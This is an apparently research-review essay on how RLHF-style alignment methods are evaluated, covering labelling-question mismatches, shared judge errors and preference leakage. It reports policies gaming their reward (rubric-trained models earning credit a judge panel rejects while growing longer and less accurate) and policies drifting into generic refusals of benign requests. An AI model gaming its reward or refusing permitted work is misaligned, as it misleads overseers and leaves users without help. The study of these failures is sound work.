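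Other evidence suggests that people and GPT-4 are closer to the truth here. Yang and colleagues read RLAIF's answers and found that the version with 7B data seemed fairly ineffective. In a separate experiment with prompts focused only on harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred RLCD to RLAIF almost as often as to plain LLaMA (80.3% and 80.8%), and less often to context distillation (69.1%).

A different reward model also ranked the three methods in the same order as people and GPT-4 did. In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models with these methods and scored them with a public reward model that gives lower scores to less harmful answers. On prompts from the same harmlessness dataset, their starting 7B model scored 9.75, RLAIF 9.39, context distillation 5.45 and RLCD 5.04. RLAIF is again close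 to the starting model, and context distillation is close to RLCD.

This is not a clean replication, though, because the policies start from a different model that had already been instruction-tuned, and the RLAIF labelling instruction is different. The paper's table of perplexities, which measure how predictable a text is to a language model, is also puzzling. For the four policies in both studies, 11 of the 12 figures are identical to those Yang and colleagues reported for an earlier model and partly different tasks. That is a reason to give the paper's other numbers less weight.

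In the remaining settings, the three evaluations rank the methods in almost the same order. The order is identical for helpfulness with 30B data if we treat RLCD and RLAIF as tied. For helpfulness with 7B data, RLAIF ranks above context distillation under the reward model and GPT-4, but 0.15 points below it in the human scores. For harmlessness with 30B data, context distillation ranks 0.09 points above RLAIF under the reward model, but slightly below it in the human and GPT-4 evaluations. These differences are too small to interpret without error bars.

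### Data from a larger model

RLCD's held-out scores are slightly lower when LLaMA-30B generates the training data than when the 7B model does, although we might expect the larger model to produce better data and therefore a better policy. The scores fall from 1.43 to 1.28 on harmlessness and from 0.98 to 0.80 on helpfulness. Each drop converts to a preference of about 54% for the policy trained on data from the 7B model.

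Evaluators compared each of the two RLCD policies with plain LLaMA, but not with each other. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLCD's win rate also falls when the larger model's data are used, from 82.8% to 78.9% on harmlessness and from 90.7% to 81.3% on helpfulness. Human scores hardly change, going from 5.44 to 5.59 on harmlessness and from 6.52 to 6.42 on helpfulness. So there is some evidence that the larger model's data made RLCD slightly worse, and very little that they made it better.

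RLAIF improves greatly on helpfulness with 30B data in all three evaluations. Its held-out score rises from 0.06 to 0.91, RLCD's win rate against it falls from 85.4% to 47.8%, and human ratings go from a clear win for RLCD to a tie.

The evaluations of harmlessness also conflict. With the larger model, RLCD's GPT-4 win rate against RLAIF falls from 84.8% to 60.3%, and its score from human raters falls from 5.62 to 4.71. RLCD did not get much worse, so most of this change must come from RLAIF getting better. Yet RLAIF's held-out score drops from 1.11 to 0.98. Someone with only the held-out scores would conclude that the larger model did nothing for RLAIF's harmlessness, while the human and GPT-4 judgments suggest that it took RLAIF from barely working to nearly matching RLCD.

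In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues describe RLCD as "dramatically better" with 7B data and "still equal or better" with 30B data. The second description fits the human scores but fits the other two evaluations less well. RLAIF was slightly ahead on helpfulness in both the GPT-4 and reward model evaluations, and well ahead on story outlines in the GPT-4 evaluation.

### What the held-out score adds

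The held-out score puts all seven policies for a task on one scale. Comparing every pair directly would take 21 comparisons, and people and GPT-4 made only six. The score also makes it easier to see why a gap between two methods changes. On helpfulness, RLCD leads RLAIF by 0.92 with 7B data but trails it by 0.11 with 30B data, a change of 1.03. RLAIF's score rises by 0.85 and RLCD's falls by 0.18. A direct comparison between the two shows that the gap closed, but not how much each method's score changed.

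The reward model was trained on the preferences of Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, who had no part in the ratings collected for this study. It also scored answers that GPT-4 might have refused to judge. When its scores agree with both other evaluations, as they do on helpfulness with 7B data, we have more reason to believe that RLCD's lead does not depend on one group of raters or on GPT-4's preferences.

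The held-out reward model score is less useful for settling a disagreement between human and GPT-4 judgments. On harmlessness with 7B data, people scored RLCD and context distillation equally, GPT-4 preferred RLCD 69.7% of the time, and the gap in reward model scores predicts a 65% preference for RLCD. The reward model's agreement with GPT-4 should count for little here, because its score for RLAIF in the same setting conflicts with both human and GPT-4 judgments.

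Human and GPT-4 evaluations conflict most on the story outlines with 30B data. People slightly preferred RLCD's outlines to RLAIF's, by 4.76 to 4.24, but GPT-4 chose RLCD's only 35.9% of the time, and the two agreed on 59% of the pairs. A held-out score would have been a valuable third evaluation, but the outlines are the only task without one.

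## Labelling instructions that ask different questions

The held-out reward model in the RLCD comparison was trained on labels that other researchers had collected for their own purposes, with their own instructions. The training data contain only prompts, answers and choices, so an instruction affects the scores only through the choices people made while following it.

Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom with bleach. One reply gives sensible directions and the other is "Sorry, I don't understand." If 95% of labellers find the directions more helpful, a reward model trained on their labels would score the directions about 2.9 higher under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the same labellers are asked which reply is more harmful, perhaps 60% would pick the directions, because bleach is somewhat dangerous and an apology isn't. A reward model trained on those labels would score the apology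 about 0.4 higher. The two reward models rank the replies in opposite orders, even though each correctly predicts how labellers answer the question it was trained on.

Unlike a reward model, an LLM judge reads its instruction every time it scores an answer, so researchers can change the question without collecting new labels or training anything.

An early example of instructions changing between training and evaluation is InstructGPT, the models OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that labellers put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, even when a request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluations, the researchers asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The same team of about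 40 contractors did both jobs.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the labellers. They divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' choices and tested the models on the fifth's. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data, so new labellers with the same instructions and similar backgrounds made little difference. The wording of a question can cause more trouble. Early in the project, labellers judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

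### The questions in the RLCD comparison

At least four different texts determined what counted as a good answer in the RLCD study.

| Source of the judgement | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF's labels | one of sixteen instructions, drawn at random for each pair | which response is more helpful |
| RLCD's labels | one of sixteen pairs of descriptions, such as "(inoffensive response)" and "(offensive response)" | "(giving a helpful response)" and "(giving an unhelpful response)" |
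| Human labels behind the held-out model | which response is more harmful | which response is more helpful and honest |
| Final judgements by people and GPT-4 | which response is "more socially acceptable, ethical, or inoffensive" | which response is more helpful |

The helpfulness questions are nearly the same, except that Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers also had to consider honesty. The harmlessness questions differ much more.

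RLAIF's sixteen instructions come from *Constitutional AI* (2022). Three list helpfulness alongside harmlessness, as in "the most helpful, honest, and harmless". Two more ask which response answers the user in a friendlier or more respectful way, and three warn against responses that are preachy, overly reactive or condescending. Six use the phrase "less harmful", usually with further conditions, and one asks which response sounds most like something Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi might say. Each pair of responses gets one instruction at random, so RLAIF's reward model learns a blend of all sixteen. RLCD's sixteen pairs of descriptions follow the same list, and three mention helpfulness, which is why Yang and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge helpfulness separately on the harmlessness prompts.

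The human harmlessness labels, by contrast, reflect only harmfulness. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into saying something harmful and, at each turn, to choose the more harmful of two responses. The dataset treats the other response as preferred. The conversation then continued from the more harmful response so that people could fully trick the model. Bai and colleagues later concluded that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others have users choose the more beneficial response instead.

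When introducing their held-out model, Yang and colleagues call it imperfect because the crowdworkers' instructions "may not correspond exactly" to the ones used for the two methods. The mismatch is probably minor for helpfulness, but it could affect the ranking for harmlessness, because a response that ignores the user's question can easily be the less harmful of two.

The final question is itself ambiguous. A response can be inoffensive without being especially ethical, and the word "or" leaves each rater to decide which quality matters most. The human raters' instructions also encouraged them to go with their initial reaction. GPT-4 had one extra instruction to choose the less unacceptable response if neither was acceptable.

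### What the human harmlessness labels reward

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Bai and colleagues' dataset. They read about 4,200 of the 42,000 responses labelled as the more harmless of a pair and sorted them into three groups. Only 11.8% were what a developer would want, such as a refusal on safety grounds or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by writing nonsense, repeating the question or asking for more information. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

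Chehbouni and colleagues warn that models trained on these labels could learn to produce failures. One of Bai and colleagues' samples fits this concern. When someone who didn't want to live anymore asked what to do, the trained policy apologised for not understanding the question. But it gave specific, sympathetic responses to several other users in distress, and one sample can't show what caused the failure.

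The audit alone doesn't show that a reward model would give failures high scores. A reward model learns from the difference between the two responses in a pair, and the audit's percentages describe only the preferred ones. If the rejected responses were nonsense just as often, the reward model wouldn't learn to score nonsense higher.

*SEAL* (2024) compares the preferred and rejected responses, but it combines the harmlessness data with the much larger helpfulness data. It classifies 94% of the preferred responses and 90% of the rejected ones as harmless, and 78% and 70% as helpful. Refusals make up 4.8% of each group. The preferred responses are therefore only slightly better on average, at least on these yes-or-no measures.

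The two audits also seem to use different definitions of harm. The harmlessness pairs make up about 26% of the dataset, so if 43.7% of their preferred responses are harmful, at least 11% of all preferred responses must be harmful. *SEAL* puts the figure at about 6%. Even people checking the labels have to choose a definition of harm, and their results depend on that choice.

### How well the labels agree

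Yang and colleagues compared the human labels with the two methods by measuring how often the held-out reward model agreed with each method's training labels. They also measured how often each method's own reward model agreed with human labels on 2,000 pairs.

| Agreement | Harmlessness, 7B data | Harmlessness, 30B data | Helpfulness, 7B data | Helpfulness, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out model with RLAIF's labels | 44% | 46% | 56% | 66% |
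| Held-out model with RLCD's labels | 54% | 60% | 68% | 74% |
| RLAIF's reward model with people | 35.6% | 45.7% | 60.6% | 66.2% |
| RLCD's reward model with people | 52.4% | 55.9% | 64.4% | 66.7% |

Random choices would agree with people 50% of the time. On helpfulness, where the questions nearly match, every figure is above that. On harmlessness, RLCD's figures are a little above 50% and RLAIF's are all below it. With 2,000 pairs, RLAIF's 35.6% is much too low to be due to chance. Always choosing the opposite of its reward model's preference would have agreed with people 64% of the time.

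Yang and colleagues suggest several reasons. Some of the scoring instructions encourage helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. A small model asked which response is "less harmful" may also choose the worse one because the prompt contains the word "harmful". That would be an error in following the instruction rather than a difference between instructions. Finally, the human labels may contain errors or biases, possibly because of the question the crowdworkers were asked.

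Different labelling questions might also explain why the held-out model scored RLAIF with 7B data well above plain LLaMA on harmlessness, while people and GPT-4 rated the two about equal. If RLAIF made the policy more evasive, a model trained on "which is more harmful?" could score its responses higher while raters looking for a socially acceptable response did not. But an error in the held-out model could produce the same scores, and the published figures aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

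### One pair of policies with two winners

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave RLAIF's labeller a few-shot prompt, which shows a model worked examples before the real question. The examples came from *Constitutional AI* and dealt only with harmlessness. The table gives the share of harmlessness prompts on which GPT-4 preferred RLCD to each version of RLAIF.

| RLCD against | More harmless | More helpful |
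|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLAIF, 7B data | 84.8% | 71.0% |
| Few-shot RLAIF, 7B data | 80.2% | 62.9% |
| Ordinary RLAIF, 30B data | 60.3% | 55.3% |
| Few-shot RLAIF, 30B data | 42.1% | 56.9% |

With 30B data, GPT-4 preferred few-shot RLAIF on harmlessness (57.9% to 42.1%) and RLCD on helpfulness (56.9% to 43.1%). If GPT-4 judged the usual 1,000 prompts, each figure is uncertain by about 3 points, so both leads are probably real. The same judge compared the same two policies both times, and the winner depended on which question it was asked.

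The policies' answers help explain the result. Few-shot RLAIF had drifted towards a single generic refusal, apologising for not knowing how to help and offering to ask some questions. It gave versions of this response to a user who wanted to break into a storage shed and to one who had only mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta. When a user asked how to make deep-dish pizza, it replied that it knew how but that it would take a lot of time. Yang and colleagues suspect that the harmlessness-only examples weakened the instructions' requests for helpfulness. They also note that the comparison is somewhat unfair to RLCD, whose prompts had no examples.

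The few-shot examples raised the RLAIF reward model's agreement with the human harmlessness labels from 45.7% to 57.0%, slightly above RLCD's 55.9%. So the reward model that agreed best with the human labels trained a policy that often gave useless answers. The researchers don't report a held-out score for this policy, but a reward model trained on the same labels might well have given it a high score.

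Another experiment removed helpfulness from the instructions altogether. RLAIF's labeller chose the response that was less harmful, less toxic, more ethical or less offensive, and RLCD used four matching pairs of descriptions. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLCD's win rates on harmlessness stayed within 5 points of those in the main experiment. But RLCD's policy now often gave responses that were irrelevant to the conversation. A harmlessness score alone would not have shown this, because irrelevant responses can still be inoffensive.

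### Rating answers and comparing them

Two instructions can lead to different labels even when they name the same criteria. Bansal and colleagues collected feedback on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, in two formats. In one, the labeller rated each answer on its own, on a scale of 1 to 7. In the other, the labeller saw two answers and chose the better one or called them equal. Both instructions mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and allowed personal judgement.

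The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences. An answer rated 5 beats one rated 4, and two answers rated 5 are tied. These preferences disagreed with the direct comparisons on 58% of 42,000 pairs labelled by GPT-3.5-Turbo and 59.4% of 500 pairs labelled by people. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.)

Most of the disagreement involves ties, because a pair counts as inconsistent whenever one format gives a tie and the other a winner.

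| Result of the two formats | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Tie in one, winner in the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

The two formats produced opposite winners for only 8.9% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's pairs and 14.2% of people's. Those rates are much less alarming than 58% or 59%, but disagreement is still high without the ties. Among pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% for people.

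Ties were common partly because of how the researchers collected the labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated most answers 5 or 6, so many pairs had equal ratings. When it compared answers directly, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. With so many ties, the ratings and comparisons would often agree by chance. Given the overall shares of ties and winners, GPT-3.5-Turbo's two sets of labels would have matched on about 38% of pairs if they had been unrelated, and they actually matched on 42%.

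Some of the remaining disagreement is noise, since people often disagree even when they use the same format. But the format also seems to change what labellers pay attention to. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down heavily, partly because they thought it didn't follow the instructions.

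Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format affects which training method wins. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. People judged the selected answers, and ordinary Alpaca answers, against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

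| Gain in win rate over ordinary Alpaca | People compare answers | People rate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

Under each format, the reward model trained on that format gave the larger gain. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained model led by 5.9 points, which is about as large a gap as chance might produce with 553 instructions. That lead disappeared when people rated answers instead, but the rating-trained model was ahead by only 0.7 points, which is practically a tie.

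The same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the evaluator. That result alone could be due to GPT-3.5-Turbo favouring answers selected with its own labels. The human results make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because neither reward model was trained on human labels.

### Separating judge error from a difference in instructions

When an evaluator and a training signal disagree, either one may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their rubric experiments to distinguish these possibilities.

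The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In half the runs, the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. In the other half, it was GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger OpenAI model that agreed on 92% of criteria in both fields. All other training settings were the same.

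The *proxy reward* is the training judge's score, again the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. The *reference reward* uses the same answers, rubrics and formula, but relies on the unanimous verdicts of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Only the judge changes, so a difference in rubrics can't explain a gap between the two rewards.

To see what the policy was learning, the researchers checked its answers to 300 test questions every 25 training steps. They looked only at criteria that the training judge had not credited at the previous check but credited now. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

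exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two panel judges reject doesn't count, so the rate is a conservative estimate.

| Run | Exploitation rate during training |
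|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two thirds of the new credit was for criteria that no panel judge considered met. The reference reward in that run rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the proxy reward kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase in exploitation.

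Both training judges made the same three kinds of mistakes, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, when it only implied the required claim, or when it gave a related idea instead of the one the rubric specified. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of more than 53,000 cases.

"Judge error" here means disagreement with a unanimous panel, which can also be wrong. When the researchers compared several judges with medical and scientific experts on other answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them less well, so its disagreement with the panel is still good evidence against it.

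For the second comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the panel and changed its instructions. They took the final policy from the medical run with the stronger training judge and compared its answers with those of the original model. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. Because the judges didn't change, a weak judge can't explain this reversal.

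| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed | What a disagreement points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge and panel, both with rubrics | answers, rubrics, formula | judge | errors in applying the rubric |
| Panel with rubrics and panel without | answers, judges | instructions and scoring format | a difference in what counts as a good answer |

The panel's ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy improved and where it got worse.

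| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the original model's, and they contained more incorrect claims. The rubrics encouraged long answers. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a correlation. They did not test it directly by training another policy with more weight on avoiding faults.

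Even without the rubrics, the panel's judges had instructions that set out five criteria, so their verdict shouldn't be treated as a measure of quality in general. The instructions told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The rubric-trained policy tended to write such lists. Many people would agree with this last instruction, especially for medical advice, but it helps explain why the result is so lopsided. The format also changed from checking criteria to rating two answers shown together, and Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that this can matter.

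On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the panel's verdicts with and without the rubrics agreed on 58.5% of the prompts where both produced a winner, compared with 27.8% in the main test. HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, with about 22% of the weight for avoiding errors or other faults. The prompts also differ, so this balance may be only part of the reason for the higher agreement.

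The experiments also roughly show how much each problem mattered. Without rubrics, the overall rating of the medical policy fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31. The better judge therefore prevented more than half of the decline, and much of the rest probably came from the rubrics. The researchers trained only one policy for each combination, so these proportions could change if the experiments were repeated.

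### Testing the effect of the instruction

The second comparison suggests that other studies could test the effect of the instruction by scoring the same answers with the same evaluator and changing only the instruction. If a method wins under its training instruction but loses under the evaluator's usual one, the two instructions reward different things. If it loses under both, a difference in instructions is unlikely to be the main reason, and errors in the training signal or the evaluator become more likely.

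Researchers can easily compare labelling questions with an LLM judge. In the RLCD study, the held-out model ranked RLAIF above context distillation on harmlessness with 7B data, while people's and GPT-4's results implied the opposite. GPT-4 could compare the two methods once with the study's final question and once with the crowdworkers' question about which response is more harmful. If it switched to RLAIF under the crowdworkers' question, that would support the idea that the labelling question caused the disagreement. If it didn't, an error in the held-out model would become the more likely explanation.

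The test needs a baseline, because verdicts on close pairs can change even when the instruction doesn't, as they did in Yagubyan's repeated comparisons. Researchers should repeat the original question, and preferably also ask a reworded version with the same meaning, to see how many verdicts change anyway. They should also keep the response format the same, or they may mistake the effect of switching from ratings to comparisons for an effect of the criteria.

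A reward model can't follow a new instruction, so the same test costs more. Researchers would have to get one set of pairs labelled under both instructions, preferably by the same people, and train a reward model on each set of labels from the same starting model. An LLM could label the pairs more cheaply, but its mistakes would affect both reward models.

A mismatch between the training instruction and the evaluator's question can be useful if the researchers can say why the evaluator's question is the one that matters. Developers may train on one question because it is cheap or easy to answer and evaluate with another because it is closer to what they want. Ouyang and colleagues did this deliberately. Their training put helpfulness first, but it would have made little sense to ignore truthfulness in the final evaluation. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, evaluating with only the training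 rubrics would have shown a clear improvement and missed the decline in accuracy.

In a comparison of two training methods, the mismatch should also be about equally large for both. If method A trains on instructions closer to the evaluator's question than method B's, A's higher score may come from the instructions rather than the method. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by giving RLAIF and RLCD instructions with similar meanings. The match wasn't perfect, because they removed many mentions of politeness from RLCD's prompts, while five of RLAIF's sixteen instructions still called for a polite, friendly or cordial response. If the held-out model scores polite responses higher, that difference should have helped RLAIF, so it is unlikely to explain RLCD's lead on harmlessness.

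## Errors that the evaluator shares with the training signal

Training pushes a policy towards whatever its training signal scores highly, including answers the signal overrates. A held-out evaluator can expose these mistakes only if it doesn't make them too. If the training judge and the evaluator both overrate confident answers, a policy that learns to sound more confident will score higher with both without its answers getting any better.

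### How much of a held-out gain is real

A simple model shows how shared errors inflate a held-out score. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. Suppose every answer has a true value V, which is whatever the researchers really want, and two scores measure V with some error:

training signal = V + e₁

evaluator's score = V + e₂

V and both errors are normally distributed with variance 1. The errors are independent of V but have correlation ρ with each other. They are independent of each other when ρ is 0 and identical when ρ is 1.

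Now suppose training raises the training signal by g. V and e₁ contribute equally to the variation in the signal, so on average each accounts for half of the increase, and true value rises by g/2. The evaluator's score reflects all of that real improvement. It also reflects a fraction ρ of the increase in e₁, which adds ρg/2. In total:

rise in the evaluator's score = g/2 + ρg/2 = g(1 + ρ)/2

If training raises the signal by 2, the results are as follows.

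| Correlation of errors (ρ) | True gain | Evaluator's gain | Share of the evaluator's gain that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

Shared errors matter most when one method's training signal shares more of them with the evaluator than another's. Suppose ρ is 0.5 for method A and 0 for method B. If both methods raise their own training signals by 2, each has a true gain of 1, but the evaluator shows a gain of 1.5 for A and 1 for B. A can score higher even when B is the better method. If B raises its signal by 2.6 instead, its true gain and its gain on the evaluator are both 1.3, which is more than A's true gain but less than A's gain on the evaluator.

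The correlation can also be negative. If the training signal penalises long answers and the evaluator overrates them, they make opposite errors, and the held-out score understates the real improvement.

We can't work out ρ from the correlation between the two scores. In this model the correlation is (1 + ρ)/2, or 0.75 when ρ is 0.5. But two more accurate scores would also have a correlation of 0.75 if their errors were unrelated and each had a variance of 1/3. To distinguish these cases, researchers need an independent measure of V, such as careful expert labels. The same ambiguity arises in the RLCD study, where the held-out model agreed with RLCD's training labels more often than with RLAIF's in all four settings. This may be because RLCD's labels are more accurate, or because they share more errors with the human labels used to train the held-out model.

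The model also assumes that the errors keep the same size and correlation however far training goes, which is unlikely for a real policy.

### Shared base models and labels

An evaluator can share a base model, labels or prompts with the training signal, or be related to the model that wrote the policy's training data. For the held-out model in the RLCD comparison, Yang and colleagues changed only the training pairs, using human-labeled pairs of answers from Anthropic's models instead of answers from LLaMA. Changing the answers protects less against shared errors than changing the base model would have.

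Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the base model matters. They trained T5, a Google language model, from scratch at three sizes, with five copies of each. At each size, the copies differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial parameters and their sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each copy, all using the same preference data. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out pairs, and for helpfulness the standard deviation in accuracy was less than one percentage point.

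The reward models differed much more when one of them picked the best of many answers. The chosen answers got higher scores from reward models made from the same copy of T5 as the model that picked them than from those made from other copies, and larger models did not close the gap. When two reward models from different copies each picked the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time.

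An evaluator with the same base model as the training signal will probably overrate the policy's answers somewhat, even if the two learned from different labels. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in two, trained a reward model on each part, and used one for training and the other for evaluation. Eisenstein and colleagues later pointed out that both reward models had the same pretraining, so this check may have understated how much the policy was exploiting errors.

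In the RLCD comparison, the shared base model should matter less when comparing RLCD with RLAIF than when comparing either method with context distillation. RLCD and RLAIF both trained their policies against LLaMA-7B reward models, so both could benefit from errors that those models share with the held-out LLaMA-7B model. Context distillation did not train against a reward model. This could be another reason, besides the mismatch in labelling questions, why the held-out model ranked RLAIF above context distillation on harmlessness with 7B data.

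A new base model would not remove errors that come from the labels, and averaging several reward models doesn't correct a mistake that all of them make. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, all the reward models, including those with different pretraining, missed some faults. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, those trained on summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short.

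Eisenstein and colleagues' main evaluator was a larger T5 model trained on the same labels as the training reward models, so they were concerned that its errors might be correlated with those of the reward models. They also used PaLM 2, a Google model not trained on those labels, to compare the answers. They ran each comparison eight times in each order and took the majority verdict.

### Errors that different models have in common

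Researchers often use a judge from another developer to make an evaluation more independent. Recent measurements suggest that this helps, but less than we might hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong, so two accurate models don't look similar just because both get most questions right. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The models' errors were correlated, and the correlation was higher for models that were more accurate or had the same developer or base architecture. This complicates the choice of evaluator, because the most accurate judges may also be the ones whose remaining mistakes are most alike. Some of the overlap may be harmless, though, since one wrong option can be closer to the truth than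 the others, and better models may choose it more often.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges in a group of ten. Ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better when the analysis ignored shared errors but not when it accounted for them.

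If ρ were 0.21 in the simple model above, about 83% of a held-out gain would be real. But 0.21 is an average over pairs of judges, and the correlation could be higher for a particular pair. It could also be different on answers from a policy trained for thousands of steps against one of the judges.

Quite different kinds of judge can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with decision models, which apply rubrics faster and more cheaply. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Using more expensive LLMs or more reasoning did not fix this. A decision model from a second vendor, built on a different base, showed a similar pattern.

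The study lists several possible causes, including literal reading of the rubric, unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, and a reluctance to give top marks, but its data can't separate them. Some of the judges' shared "errors" may not be errors, because the human raters disagreed with each other on some answers.

### Preference leakage

An evaluator can also be related to the model that wrote the policy's training data. A policy trained to imitate GPT-4o's answers picks up some of GPT-4o's habits, and GPT-4o may give higher scores to answers with those habits when it acts as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect.

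The judge and the model that wrote the data can be related in three ways. They can be the same model, one can be fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, using Mistral-7B in one series and Qwen-2.5-14B in the other. Neither student model had previous instruction training, so neither had already learned from another assistant's answers. The three large models then acted as judges, comparing the students in pairs on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

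If judges were unbiased, it should make little difference which one compared two students. Li and colleagues' preference leakage score measures how much difference it makes. For each student, they take the win rate from the judge that wrote its training data, subtract the average of its win rates from the two judges, and divide by that average. The score is the mean of the two students' results, expressed as a percentage. For example, if each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, each student's win rate is 60% from one judge and 40% from the other. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so the score is 20%.

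| Judges (each wrote one student's data) | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the bias is equal on both sides, a score of 23.6% means each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins. A bias this large could easily decide a comparison between two similar methods.

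The scores near zero for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 are harder to interpret because the measure detects only disagreement between judges. It would be zero if neither judge were biased or if both overrated the same habits to the same degree. Both large scores involve Gemini, which is consistent with GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 having similar preferences.

In Li and colleagues' tests with the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the bias was smaller when the judge and the model that wrote the data were less closely related.

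| Relation between judge and writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance results, almost all of the bias remained even though the judge wrote none of the final student's data. A first student picked up the judge's habits, and its answers then trained the final student. Such indirect influence would be hard to spot in practice, since developers often don't know or don't disclose where all their training text came from.

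How the student learns also matters. Training it to imitate a related model's answers gave a score of 23.6%. The score fell to 5.2% when the related model only chose between the student's own answers and the student was trained on those choices with direct preference optimisation. The second setup is closer to RLAIF, where AI feedback also takes the form of labels. The result suggests that a judge's habits spread more through the text it writes than through its choices, but the evidence comes from a single pair of judges and one type of preference training.

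Recognition doesn't seem to explain why judges favour their own students. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did no better than guessing. The answers did have recognisable differences, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart identified the writer 82.4% of the time.

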